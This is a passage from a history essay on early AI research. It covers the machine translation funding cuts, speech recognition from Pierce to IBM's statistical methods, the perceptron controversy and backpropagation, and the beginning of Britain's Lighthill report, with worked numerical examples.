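| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are smaller than the garbled samples suggest, and readers might have accepted them if human translation had not been available. Corrected machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words and delivered fifty pages in fifteen days, whereas the Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average. The service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

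The committee also asked 23 translators to translate one document and correct a machine translation of another. Correcting took the four fastest translators longer than translating, but it was quicker for eleven of the other nineteen.

The three sponsors had spent about $20 million on machine translation over ten years. This was more than the roughly $13 million the government spent each year on translation itself, so even complete success would have saved little. The committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science and improving human translation, partly with machine aids. Translators in West Germany already used one such aid, a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small test there, translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average.

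The committee wanted research on computers and language to continue. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it at four or five centres, more than the sponsors had spent on machine translation in an average year. He argued that work with miniature models had been seriously deceptive, and that real problems appeared only with large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

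The cuts had more effect than this proposal. American funding for translation research dried up after the report, according to Communications of the ACM. Nelson (1967), writing in Science, found only a few American institutions still working on translation, including Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Research did not stop immediately, according to the translation company Pangeanic, and a group at Wayne State University carried on. The cuts also hurt research on language processing more broadly, because most of the funded work in that field was on full-scale translation (Hutchins, 1996). The report was not the only cause of the decline in funding. National Academy of Sciences figures show that the Air Force, the largest sponsor, had already reduced its spending from $2 million in the 1964 fiscal year to $680,000 in 1965.

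Groups that kept their funding made only limited progress, which suggests that the cuts were not what held translation back. A Montreal group built a system that translated weather forecasts every day from 1977, but forecasts use few words and even fewer sentence patterns. The European Community funded Eurotra, a large rule-based project, from 1978 to 1992, but it never produced a working translator. More money for written rules would probably have produced similar results. Funding the large text collections that Pierce wanted might have helped more, since later methods depended on them.

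### Pierce's letter and ARPA's speech programme

Pierce was harsher about speech recognition. His 1969 letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, "Whither Speech Recognition?", compared the field's appeal to sponsors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He argued that people can understand unclear speech because they know the language and the subject, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need something like a native speaker's knowledge and intelligence. He also accused researchers of building gadgets without doing the experiments that would show why they worked or failed. Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only after he left in 1971.

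In 1971 the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a five-year speech programme costing about $15 million. Its target for 1976 was a system that could follow continuous speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target on time. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 per cent of sentences.

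Harpy's task was easier than the size of its vocabulary suggests. Speakers could use only sentences that fitted a fixed grammar for requesting documents, so on average only about 33 words could come next at any point. A rival system from Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed nearly 200, and it understood fewer than half of the sentences spoken to it. Harpy was also slow, needing about a minute of computing for each second of speech. ARPA, which was also cutting other AI work, turned down proposals for a follow-up programme and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until the mid-1980s.

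Most of the programme's money went to systems that combined hand-written knowledge of sounds, grammar and the subject. Harpy instead merged such knowledge into one network of possible sentences and searched it for the path that best matched the sound. Its designers took this idea from Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program by James Baker. Baker had treated speech as a problem in probability, as researchers at IBM were also doing.

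### Choosing the most probable words

IBM wanted new uses for its large computers, and in the early 1970s it set up a speech group under Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist. The group asked which words the speaker had most probably said, given the sound. By a basic law of probability, Bayes' rule,

P(words given sound) = P(words) × P(sound given words) ÷ P(sound).

P(sound) is the same for every choice of words, so the program can ignore it and choose the words that maximise P(words) × P(sound given words). The first factor is the probability that someone would say those words, and the second is the probability that saying them would produce the recorded sound.

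Suppose a customer in a restaurant says "I would like some" and then two syllables that could be "ice cream" or "I scream". With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | P(words) | P(sound given words) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice cream | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.0000015 |
| I scream | 0.0000001 | 0.020 | 0.000000002 |

"I scream" fits the sound slightly better, but the program rates "ice cream" 750 times as likely overall because people say it far more often after those words. The program can make this choice without being told that ice cream is food.

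The program estimated P(words) by counting. If "ice" occurs 2,000 times in a collection of text and "cream" follows it 500 times, the probability of "cream" after "ice" is about 500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.25. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. IBM's version used the two preceding words instead of one. For P(sound given words), the group used hidden Markov models. These represent a word as a chain of short sounds, each of which can produce a range of signals with different probabilities. The program estimated those probabilities from recordings of people reading known texts.

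### The same formula for translation

In the late 1980s Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and others in the IBM group applied the formula to translation from French. Given a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence that maximised

P(English) × P(French given English).

The word-for-word translation of *J'ai faim*, "I have hunger", might score well on the second factor, but it scores badly on the first because English speakers hardly ever say it. "I am hungry" can therefore score higher overall.

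To estimate the second factor, the group used proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both languages. The text did not mark which French word matched which English one, so the program had to infer the matches. Suppose it has only two pairs, *la maison* with "the house" and *la fleur* with "the flower". It starts by treating every match within a pair as equally likely. But *la* occurs with "the" in both pairs and with "house" in only one, so the program raises the probability that *la* matches "the". This makes *maison* the better match for "house", and the program repeats the calculation until the probabilities barely change.

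Counts of word sequences can sometimes substitute for knowledge of the world. The French for playpen is *parc*, which also means park, so *dans le parc* is a much more common phrase than *dans le stylo* ("in the writing pen"). A system that relied on such counts might therefore translate "pen" correctly in the sentence about Little John's box, without any information about the sizes of boxes and pens. But it might also use *parc* in a sentence about ink in a pen, because the two previous words, *dans le*, would be the same in both sentences and it would have nothing else to go on.

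In 1990, the IBM group reported that its program had translated 73 sentences from the parliamentary proceedings, and that it judged just under half of the translations acceptable. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, calls IBM's translation results spectacular, which seems generous for the early ones. Within a few years, the statistical approach had caught up with decades of hand-written rules, but had not clearly beaten them. In tests ARPA sponsored in 1992 and 1993, judges rated a later version of the program above Systran, an established rule-based program, for fluency, but below it for how much of the meaning it conveyed.

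### How linguists received it

Many linguists thought the whole approach was a mistake. Noam Chomsky, the most influential of them, had argued in 1957 that grammar could not rest on word frequencies. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, but at the time nobody had said either, so a count would give both a probability of zero. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion.

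The argument works against simple counting, but a program can estimate the probability of an unseen sequence from similar ones it has seen. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested a statistical model that did this, and it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

AI researchers resisted for a different reason. Like Bar-Hillel, they thought understanding language required knowledge. A standard example was the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", where a reader has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks, quoted in Communications of the ACM, observed that almost all AI language programs strongly emphasized knowledge. The hostility was mutual, and Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist.

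When the IBM group submitted its translation paper to the 1988 International Conference on Computational Linguistics, an anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added that "the crude force of computers is not science." This is good evidence of an entrenched paradigm, because the reviewer rejected the method on the basis of a nearly forty-year-old opinion, formed when hardly anyone could have tested it.

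The conference accepted the paper anyway, and by about 1992, only four years later, statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language research. IBM had funded Jelinek's group since the early 1970s, so hostile academics could not cut off its money. They could still limit how many people worked on the method, since students learned to write grammars and few laboratories outside IBM worked on anything else.

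### Computers, text and what came next

Even with IBM's money, the group was short of computing power. By 1984 it had a system that reliably transcribed words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but according to Communications of the ACM, a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. If a night is ten hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say, the system was about 7,000 times too slow for conversation. At the rate of improvement Moravec measured, the same money bought about a thirtieth as much computing in 1974, so each sentence would have taken about 30 nights.

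Text was also scarce. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but identifying the rest takes a great deal of text. Before the web, few large collections were machine-readable. Few universities could have produced a collection like IBM's largest, the 100 million machine-readable words it had transcribed from documents in its own antitrust case.

By the end of the 1990s, people could dictate continuous speech to an ordinary home computer. Better hardware was probably only part of the reason. At Moravec's rate, a given budget bought nearly 200 times as much computing in 1999 as in 1984, which leaves a factor of about forty to explain. Computers improved faster than Moravec's rate in the 1990s, but programmers also found better ways to discard unlikely word sequences early. If more people had worked on that problem in the 1970s and 1980s, they could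 have found some of these methods sooner.

After neural networks became popular again in the 2010s, researchers replaced the separate probability tables with a single network that translates whole sentences. Google moved its translation service to this method in 2016. The network still learns from human translations which output is likely, but it can use every word of the sentence, and later systems can use the whole document. A large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, will normally interpret "pen" as a playpen in the example of Little John's box.

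By 2025 such models were among the best translation systems. The organisers of that year's Conference on Machine Translation deliberately chose difficult texts because the older tests had become too easy. In 2026 anyone with a phone can get a usable translation between major languages for free within seconds, though quality is lower for languages with little text online. Where mistakes are costly, professional translators often correct machine drafts, as Bar-Hillel recommended. He also foresaw the main risk, warning in 1960 that a smooth translation with occasional errors could be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because readers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

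Dostert's forecast was wrong by about half a century. Most of that delay was unavoidable, since before the 1980s even a rich laboratory lacked the computing power and text that the successful methods needed. If more researchers had taken up statistical methods in the early 1970s, and sponsors had paid for the large text collections that Pierce wanted, usable dictation and translation might have come five to ten years earlier.

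## The perceptron and the turn away from neural networks

Machines that learned from examples existed before IBM's speech group built one. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort simple images into categories. For several years it had sponsors, publicity and imitators, but by the mid-1970s few people who called themselves AI researchers worked on neural networks. The approach came back in the 1980s with a training method that had been in print for more than ten years, so one might suspect that an entrenched paradigm had kept it out.

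### The Mark I

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds basic research for the US Navy, sponsored the first machine, the Mark I. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes its hardware, which filled a room. A grid of 400 photocells acted as a retina. Fixed wires connected the photocells, mostly at random, to 512 association units. Each association unit could have up to 40 incoming connections and switched on if its incoming signals reached a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, whose pattern of on and off was the machine's answer. Only the connections to the response units could change. Each of these 512 adjustable connections, or weights, was a potentiometer, a dial like a volume control, turned by a small motor.

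Rosenblatt made the wiring random on purpose. He believed that the fine wiring of the brain was largely random too, and he wanted to show that a machine could work without an exact plan, unlike a digital computer, in which one misplaced wire may stop everything.

A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the sum reaches its threshold. After each example a trainer compares the output with the right answer (the target). A connection with weight w that carried signal v then changes by the rule

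new w = old w + η × (target − output) × v,

where η (eta) is a step size between 0 and 1. If the answer was right, nothing changes. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, every active connection gets stronger, and if it switched on wrongly, every active connection gets weaker.

One example is a unit with three inputs, a threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2. It should switch on for pattern A (signals 1, 0, 1) and stay off for pattern B (signals 0, 1, 1).

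| Stage | Weights | Sum for A | Sum for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, off (wrong) | 0.4, off (right) |
| After correcting A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.7, on (right) | 0.6, on (wrong) |
| After correcting B | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, on (right) | 0.2, off (right) |

The first correction adds 0.2 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.2 to the first and third weights and leaves the second alone, because its signal was 0. This fixes A but spoils B, since both patterns use the third connection. The next correction repairs B without losing A. (In general the trainer has to adjust the threshold as well, by treating it as one more weight.)

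Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that if any set of weights can do a task, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, said that he did not believe this at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem does not apply to tasks that no set of weights can do.

In the same year, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford published a similar rule with a difference that later became important. They made each correction proportional to the gap between the target and the sum before the threshold was applied.

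### What the Navy told the press

ONR announced the project in Washington in July 1958, before the Mark I existed. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, the newspaper reported Rosenblatt as saying that future perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that after one more difficult step they would hear speech in one language and instantly translate it into another.

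The demonstration was much more modest. A perceptron simulated on an IBM 704 correctly classified 97 of 100 squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field. It grouped images by how many photocells they had in common, so it could separate left from right without learning what a square is. It could not separate squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the same field.

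Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. But he had contributed to the exaggeration himself, writing in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding at ONR, defended the publicity, arguing that a government office has to show the public what it pays for.

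Olazaran thinks short histories of the field miss the point when they blame these claims for the backlash, as they often do. A comparison with symbolic AI supports him. Herbert Simon's forecasts from the same years were at least as bold and did it no visible harm. The 1970 Life article about the robot Shakey was worse than anything in the Times, but Charles Rosen, whose group built the robot, called it "a good article in some ways" because of the notoriety it brought.

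### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. The four possible inputs would require four inequalities:

| x₁ | x₂ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any that do.

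A network with a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, can compute exclusive-or, switching on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. One hidden unit has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1, so it switches on if at least one input is on. Another has two weights of 1 and a threshold of 2, so it switches on only if both are on. The output unit has a weight of +1 from the first hidden unit, a weight of −1 from the second, and a threshold of 1. With one input on, its sum is 1 − 0 = 1, and it switches on. With both on, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and with both off it is 0 − 0 = 0, so the output unit stays off in either case.

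The Mark I could have solved exclusive-or with the right wiring, although *The Perceptron* (Indian Institute of Science, 2026) presents the problem as one it could never solve. The machine already had a layer of association units, and for two given photocells, one unit that switched on only when both were lit would have been enough to complete the calculation. But random wiring fixed the association units in advance, so if the machine lacked the one it needed, it could not learn to make it.

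### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky had built a neural-network machine in 1951. He and Rosenblatt had attended the same high school in the Bronx, and in the late 1950s and early 1960s they argued so fiercely at conferences that others came to watch. Rosen suspected that Minsky resented Rosenblatt, a newcomer, for becoming famous in a field that Minsky had abandoned for lack of success. *Perceptrons*, the book Minsky published with Seymour Papert in 1969, is mainly mathematics and reports no experiments. In *reading perceptron book*, a guide to the theorems, Liu recommends reading the book like a textbook on Turing machines.

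The central idea is the order of a perceptron, the largest number of retina points connected to any one association unit. In a perceptron of low order, each association unit receives only a small part of the picture, and the response unit can only add up the weighted outputs of these units. Minsky and Papert asked which properties of a whole picture such a sum can determine.

One of their test cases was parity, whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that at least one association unit has to be connected to every point on the retina. Parity depends on how many points are lit, not on which ones, so one can average the weights of a working machine over every rearrangement of the points and the machine will still work. Its sum then depends only on t, the number of lit points. If no unit is connected to more than k points, the sum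 is a polynomial in t of degree at most k, which can cross the threshold at most k times. But the right answer changes each time t goes up by one, so the sum has to cross the threshold as many times as the retina has points, and k must be at least that large. The Mark I would have needed k = 400, and its units had at most 40 connections.

The weights can also become impractically large. If each association unit switches on only when all its points are lit, and the weights are averaged as above, the largest weight for parity at least doubles with every point added. For 400 points it has 121 digits, which no potentiometer could hold. Other kinds of association unit avoid such large weights. The exclusive-or network extends to any number of points with units for "at least one", "at least two", "at least three" and so on, and weights that alternate between +1 and −1. But each of those units must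 be connected to the whole retina.

A picture is connected if its lit points form a single piece. Minsky and Papert proved that the order needed to decide this grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points, so no fixed order works for pictures of every size. But the cube root grows slowly. By the construction that Liu describes, a suitably shaped retina of about 400 points needs an order of at least 3, and one of a million points needs about 50. On its own, the theorem ruled out nothing that the Mark I might have done. It was more telling alongside the book's other result that an ordinary step-by-step program can easily test for connectedness. The program can do this by simulating a robot that crawls over the picture, storing only two locations.

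All these results concern perceptrons with a fixed first layer. Minsky and Papert had no such theorems about networks that could learn in several layers. They offered their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks with enough layers can compute any logical function, but they could not train them. When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's rule can correct the last layer of weights, because the trainer knows what the output should have been. It cannot correct the earlier layers, because the trainer does not know what each hidden unit should have done.

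### When the decline began

In the usual account, the book ended the research. IISc says it triggered the first AI winter, and The Open University notes that it is often credited with ending the perceptron's generous funding. Thomas Haigh, who has doubts about that winter, describes the 1970s as a time of steady growth for AI researchers in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. If he is right, neural networks disappeared from AI while the rest of the field was growing, so a general collapse cannot explain their disappearance.

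Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* retold the dispute as a version of Snow White, in which he and Minsky bring back a pig's heart as false proof that neural networks are dead. Readers took their book, *Perceptrons*, to show that neural networks were finished, when it had demonstrated "something much less". The tale follows the account given by neural-network researchers in the 1980s. Papert did not accept that account entirely, but he admitted that some hostility lay behind the book.

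In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Olazaran argues that the institutions behind symbolic AI turned a result about one kind of neural network into a verdict on all of them. In his view, people can always interpret a scientific result in more than one way, and a controversy ends when one side has so much money, authority and support that the other can no longer contest its interpretation. Textbooks then present that interpretation as fact, and the losing side finds it harder every year to sound plausible. By the late 1960s, symbolic AI had this advantage in laboratories, sponsors and students.

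Olazaran also holds that a theory's technical superiority results from the end of a controversy, and so cannot be what ended it. This goes too far, because the four-inequality proof about exclusive-or holds regardless of who receives grants. But nobody had a comparable proof about networks with trained hidden layers, and the judgment on those networks did rest on authority.

Yuxi Liu dates the decline earlier. In a companion essay on the controversy, Liu concludes that neural networks died in the 1960s because researchers could not scale them up, and revived when backpropagation made this possible. The later work of the three main American groups fits this account well. At Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Rosen's group had worked since 1960 on Minos, the largest neural-network machine of the period, with money from the US Army. After its second contract ended in January 1966, the group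 turned to the robot Shakey, which it programmed with symbolic methods. Widrow's group at Stanford built a network with 1,000 adjustable weights and began to study networks with two adjustable layers, but found no good way to train them. Widrow moved on to adaptive filters, which remove noise and echoes from signals. His group had named its basic unit the adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron", but later changed the full name to "adaptive linear element" because neurons had gone out of fashion. Rosenblatt spent part of the late 1960s testing whether extracts from the brains of trained rats could pass on what the rats had learned. He died in a sailing accident in 1971.

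The leading groups were already moving away from neural networks before 1969. This does not entirely clear Minsky and Papert of responsibility, because they had started their study in the early 1960s and Minsky had been arguing against perceptrons in public for years. Olazaran reports that one of their motives was how the agencies were dividing their money. But Widrow and Rosen had found in their own laboratories, independently of Minsky, that they could not train two layers.

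### Money and textbooks

The available figures allow only a rough comparison of funding for perceptrons and symbolic AI. In 1958 the Navy put the cost of the first perceptron at about $100,000. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2 million to start Project MAC, and it provided a similar or larger sum every year after that. The project was mainly for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but it also included Minsky's AI group. If even a third of the money reached the group, it received several times the cost of the Mark I each year. ARPA also funded AI at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. According to *The Perceptron's Fall*, a chapter in KubeDojo's online course, Olazaran quotes Marvin Denicoff of ONR as saying that ARPA supported symbolic AI with far more money than ONR gave Rosenblatt. The gap opened about six years before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book's theorems cannot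 have caused it.

Equipment partly explained the difference. Rosen recalled that his group had no computer at first and had to build every circuit it wanted to test. All three laboratories therefore spent much of their effort making weights: motor-driven dials at Cornell, electroplated resistors at Stanford, and magnetic cores at SRI. A researcher in Minsky's group, by contrast, could try a new idea by typing in a program.

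The well-funded laboratories also trained the people who wrote the textbooks. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and three had done their doctorates under Minsky. The most widely used was by Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory. It never mentions neural networks, although Winston specialised in learning and vision, the two subjects in which neural networks later did best. Its main rival, Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, dismisses them in two sentences. Rich wrote that many people had tried to build learning programs from random networks and that none had met with "any degree of success".

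This was unfair to the perceptron, which did learn some things, but roughly right about networks with more layers as they stood in 1983. It mattered because so many students read it. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. This larger generation learned that AI consisted of search, logic and the representation of knowledge. People do not improve a method they have never heard of, so its results stay poor and textbook writers have no reason to include it. In 1994 a professor of AI at Manchester listed neural networks as the field's most recent success, as though they were new.

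One of Haigh's seven books, a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, is a partial exception. Duda and Hart, who had both worked in SRI's neural-network group, explained Rosenblatt's and Widrow's learning rules, but as statistical methods for drawing boundaries between classes.

Neural network research survived under labels such as pattern recognition. According to Communications of the ACM, the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek argues that pattern recognition had always been a largely separate community, much of it based in engineering schools. In the 1970s the engineers Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan published on neural networks, as did American psychologists such as James Anderson. These researchers had posts and journals, but not ARPA's computers or a stream of AI students.

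### Backpropagation

These researchers lacked a way to train hidden layers, which calculus later provided. A unit with a threshold is hard to train because a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, but at some point suddenly flips it. If a smooth curve rising from 0 to 1 replaces the threshold, every small change in a weight changes the output a little. One can then calculate which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and how steeply the error falls.

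Backpropagation does this for all the weights in one sweep from the output back towards the input. Let y be the output, t the target, and h the output of a hidden unit that feeds the output unit through a connection of weight w. With the usual curve, whose slope at height y is y(1 − y), the correction signals are

output unit: d = (t − y) × y(1 − y)

hidden unit: e = d × w × h(1 − h).

A weight into the hidden unit then changes by η × e × v, where η is the step size and v is the signal the weight carried. If the target is 1, the output is 0.6, and w and h are both 0.5, then d = 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096 and e = 0.096 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.012. With an input of 1 and a step size of 1, the weight rises by 0.012. The hidden unit has no target of its own, so the rule instead uses its share of the output error, which depends on how strongly it influenced the output. Widrow and Hoff's rule is the special case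 with one layer and no curve.

Several people had worked out all or part of backpropagation long before 1986. Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes a procedure for "back-propagating" corrections to earlier layers, but he used threshold units, which have no slope, so he had to adjust the hidden layer partly by chance. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, engineers who calculated flight paths, had the essential mathematics by 1961. In 1962 Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart published a simpler derivation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, gave a general version for computer programs in 1970. Of these people, only Rosenblatt was trying to train a neural network.

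Paul Werbos derived backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. He had neural networks in mind, but the thesis was about forecasting in the social sciences, so an AI student had little reason to read it. Werbos later said that he had tried to interest Minsky in the idea in the early 1970s, without success. He published an account aimed at neural networks in 1982, and David Parker and Yann LeCun had each derived the method independently by 1985.

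In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described backpropagation in Nature, and the method quickly became widely known. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had trained in psychology as well as AI. In a longer account the same year, they showed networks learning exclusive-or and parity, the problems Minsky and Papert had used to show the perceptron's limits.

### Could a 1970 computer have done it?

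A network that LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories published in 1989 makes a good test, because it was small and did something useful. It read handwritten digits from American ZIP codes, and got about 5 per cent of new ones wrong. It had 64,660 connections, and its training consisted of 23 passes through 7,291 images. For each image, a connection needs about six arithmetic operations, two on the way forward and four on the way back. The whole training therefore took about

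64,660 × 6 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 65 billion

floating-point operations (FLOP). LeCun's group needed about three days on a Sun workstation, or 250,000 operations a second, which was perhaps a quarter of what the machine could do at its best. The table assumes the same loss on three computers that were on sale by 1970. The PDP-10 was a standard machine in AI laboratories, and the other two were the leading scientific computers of their time. The speeds are round figures and could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

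| Computer | Operations a second at its best | Time to train the network |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | 100,000 | 30 days |
| CDC 6600 | 1 million | 3 days |
| CDC 7600 | 10 million | 7 hours |

An AI laboratory could thus have done one training run even on its own machine. But getting a network right takes more than one run. A hundred runs would have taken eight years on a PDP-10 and one month on a CDC 7600. A 7600 cost about $5 million, or some $115 an hour spread over five years of continuous use. The month would therefore have cost about $80,000 before staff and electricity, which is less than the Navy expected to pay for the Mark I. A determined sponsor could have afforded the experiment, but it was beyond a graduate student's means.

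Training examples were scarce but obtainable. SRI collected several thousand hand-printed characters in the 1960s. The network's design was a harder obstacle. LeCun's network also depended on using the same small detectors across the whole image, so its 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 separate weights. Fukushima published a network of this kind in 1980, so a group in 1970 would have had to invent the design as well or accept more mistakes.

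The main obstacle to neural networks seems to have changed over time. Around 1960 researchers lacked both a training method and digital computers to test one on. By 1970 computers were good enough for small networks, but researchers still lacked the method, although its mathematics had been published in journals they did not read. After 1974 Werbos had the method, but using it required someone with a large computer who still wanted to train a neural network, and the big AI laboratories had stopped producing such people.

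More money in the 1960s might not have helped much. Three funded groups had capable people who knew exactly what they were looking for, but they did not find it, probably because they used only units that were either on or off. The case for an avoidable delay is much stronger for the 1970s, when the approach met the conditions for entrenchment: the method existed, small versions could run on the computers of the time, and few researchers worked on it, mainly because of a judgement about a different kind of network.

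Without that judgement, useful small networks might have arrived as early as the late 1970s instead of the late 1980s. But the machines the Navy promised in 1958, which would recognise people and translate speech, needed far more computing power than anyone could have bought for decades.

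## The Lighthill report and the funding cuts of the 1970s

By the late 1960s most AI funding went to laboratories that practised symbolic AI and had made ambitious promises. According to Hans Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. When the decade ended, no such machine was close to being built. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticised AI research and damaged the field in Britain, and around the same time the leading American laboratories found military money harder to get. Many histories call this period the first AI winter.

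### Why Britain asked an outsider

The Science Research Council (SRC), the main sponsor of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The largest group was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie's department was building Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts using a camera and a mechanical hand. According to the introduction to an online edition of Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973), Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

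The SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, turned to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with AI, and he listed 51 people whose writings or comments he had drawn on. He later estimated that he had worked 39 days, for which he charged £491.40.

Historians disagree about how far the report's conclusions were settled in advance. Thomas Haigh, in *Communications of the ACM*, says its purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) draws on the archives and claims only that the SRC gave the apparently independent report "a preliminary steer". The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that costs worried the council. Haigh's version goes further than Agar's summary of the evidence, because the SRC could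 have steered the report towards scepticism without having decided to close one laboratory.

Michie also objected to the procedure. In June 1972 the SRC's own computing committee published a review that earmarked machine intelligence for more support. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, describes Lighthill's report as a later, private document that pushed this agreed plan aside. The letters in Agar's notes suggest that the two inquiries overlapped, since Flowers was writing to Lighthill by September 1971 and Lighthill was consulting researchers by February 1972. But Michie was right that the council had favourable advice from people who knew the subject, and that the outsider's advice prevailed.

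### Three kinds of research

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | To replace people in particular tasks | Reading print, translation, theorem proving | Worth supporting, though often disappointing |
| B: building robots, or "bridge" work | To link the other two | Robots that see and handle objects, programs that converse | No good case for it |
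| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | To explain brains and behaviour | Models of the cerebellum, memory and vision | Worth supporting |

Lighthill argued that automation belonged with engineering and computer science, and the study of the nervous system with biology and psychology. In his view, only the bridge work could make AI a single field, and it deserved money only if it helped the work on either side. He thought it had helped very little. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human functions without replacing people in any useful work, which made the bridge work sound pointless from the start. He also repeated a suggestion that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. According to Michie, Lighthill asked to see Freddy when he visited Edinburgh but did not want anyone to run it or explain it.

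Agar's reinterpretation makes the report look less like an attack on AI in particular. Throughout his career, Lighthill held that the best research stays close to practical problems. He had delayed a famous 1952 paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. He applied the same standard to his own subject, and robot research that served neither industry nor biology failed to meet it. Agar points out that Michie had drawn nearly the same map of the field as Lighthill for the SRC in the 1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them.

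McCarthy replied in his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill's three categories left out what should be AI's main activity, studying the structure of information and of problem solving for its own sake. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so a researcher can study looking ahead without building a product or a model of the brain. This answers the classification well, because a subject with its own questions does not need to justify itself as a link between two others, but it doesn't show that researchers were making progress on those questions.

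The specialists whose comments the SRC printed with the report were divided. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland thought the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research and that it deserved support. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. More surprisingly, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led another AI group at Edinburgh, did too. His one objection was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software.

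### The argument from combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. Researchers had shown that programs could solve small problems by searching through possible steps, and hoped the same programs would solve large ones on faster machines. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If a program has ten possible steps at each stage of a proof, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further.

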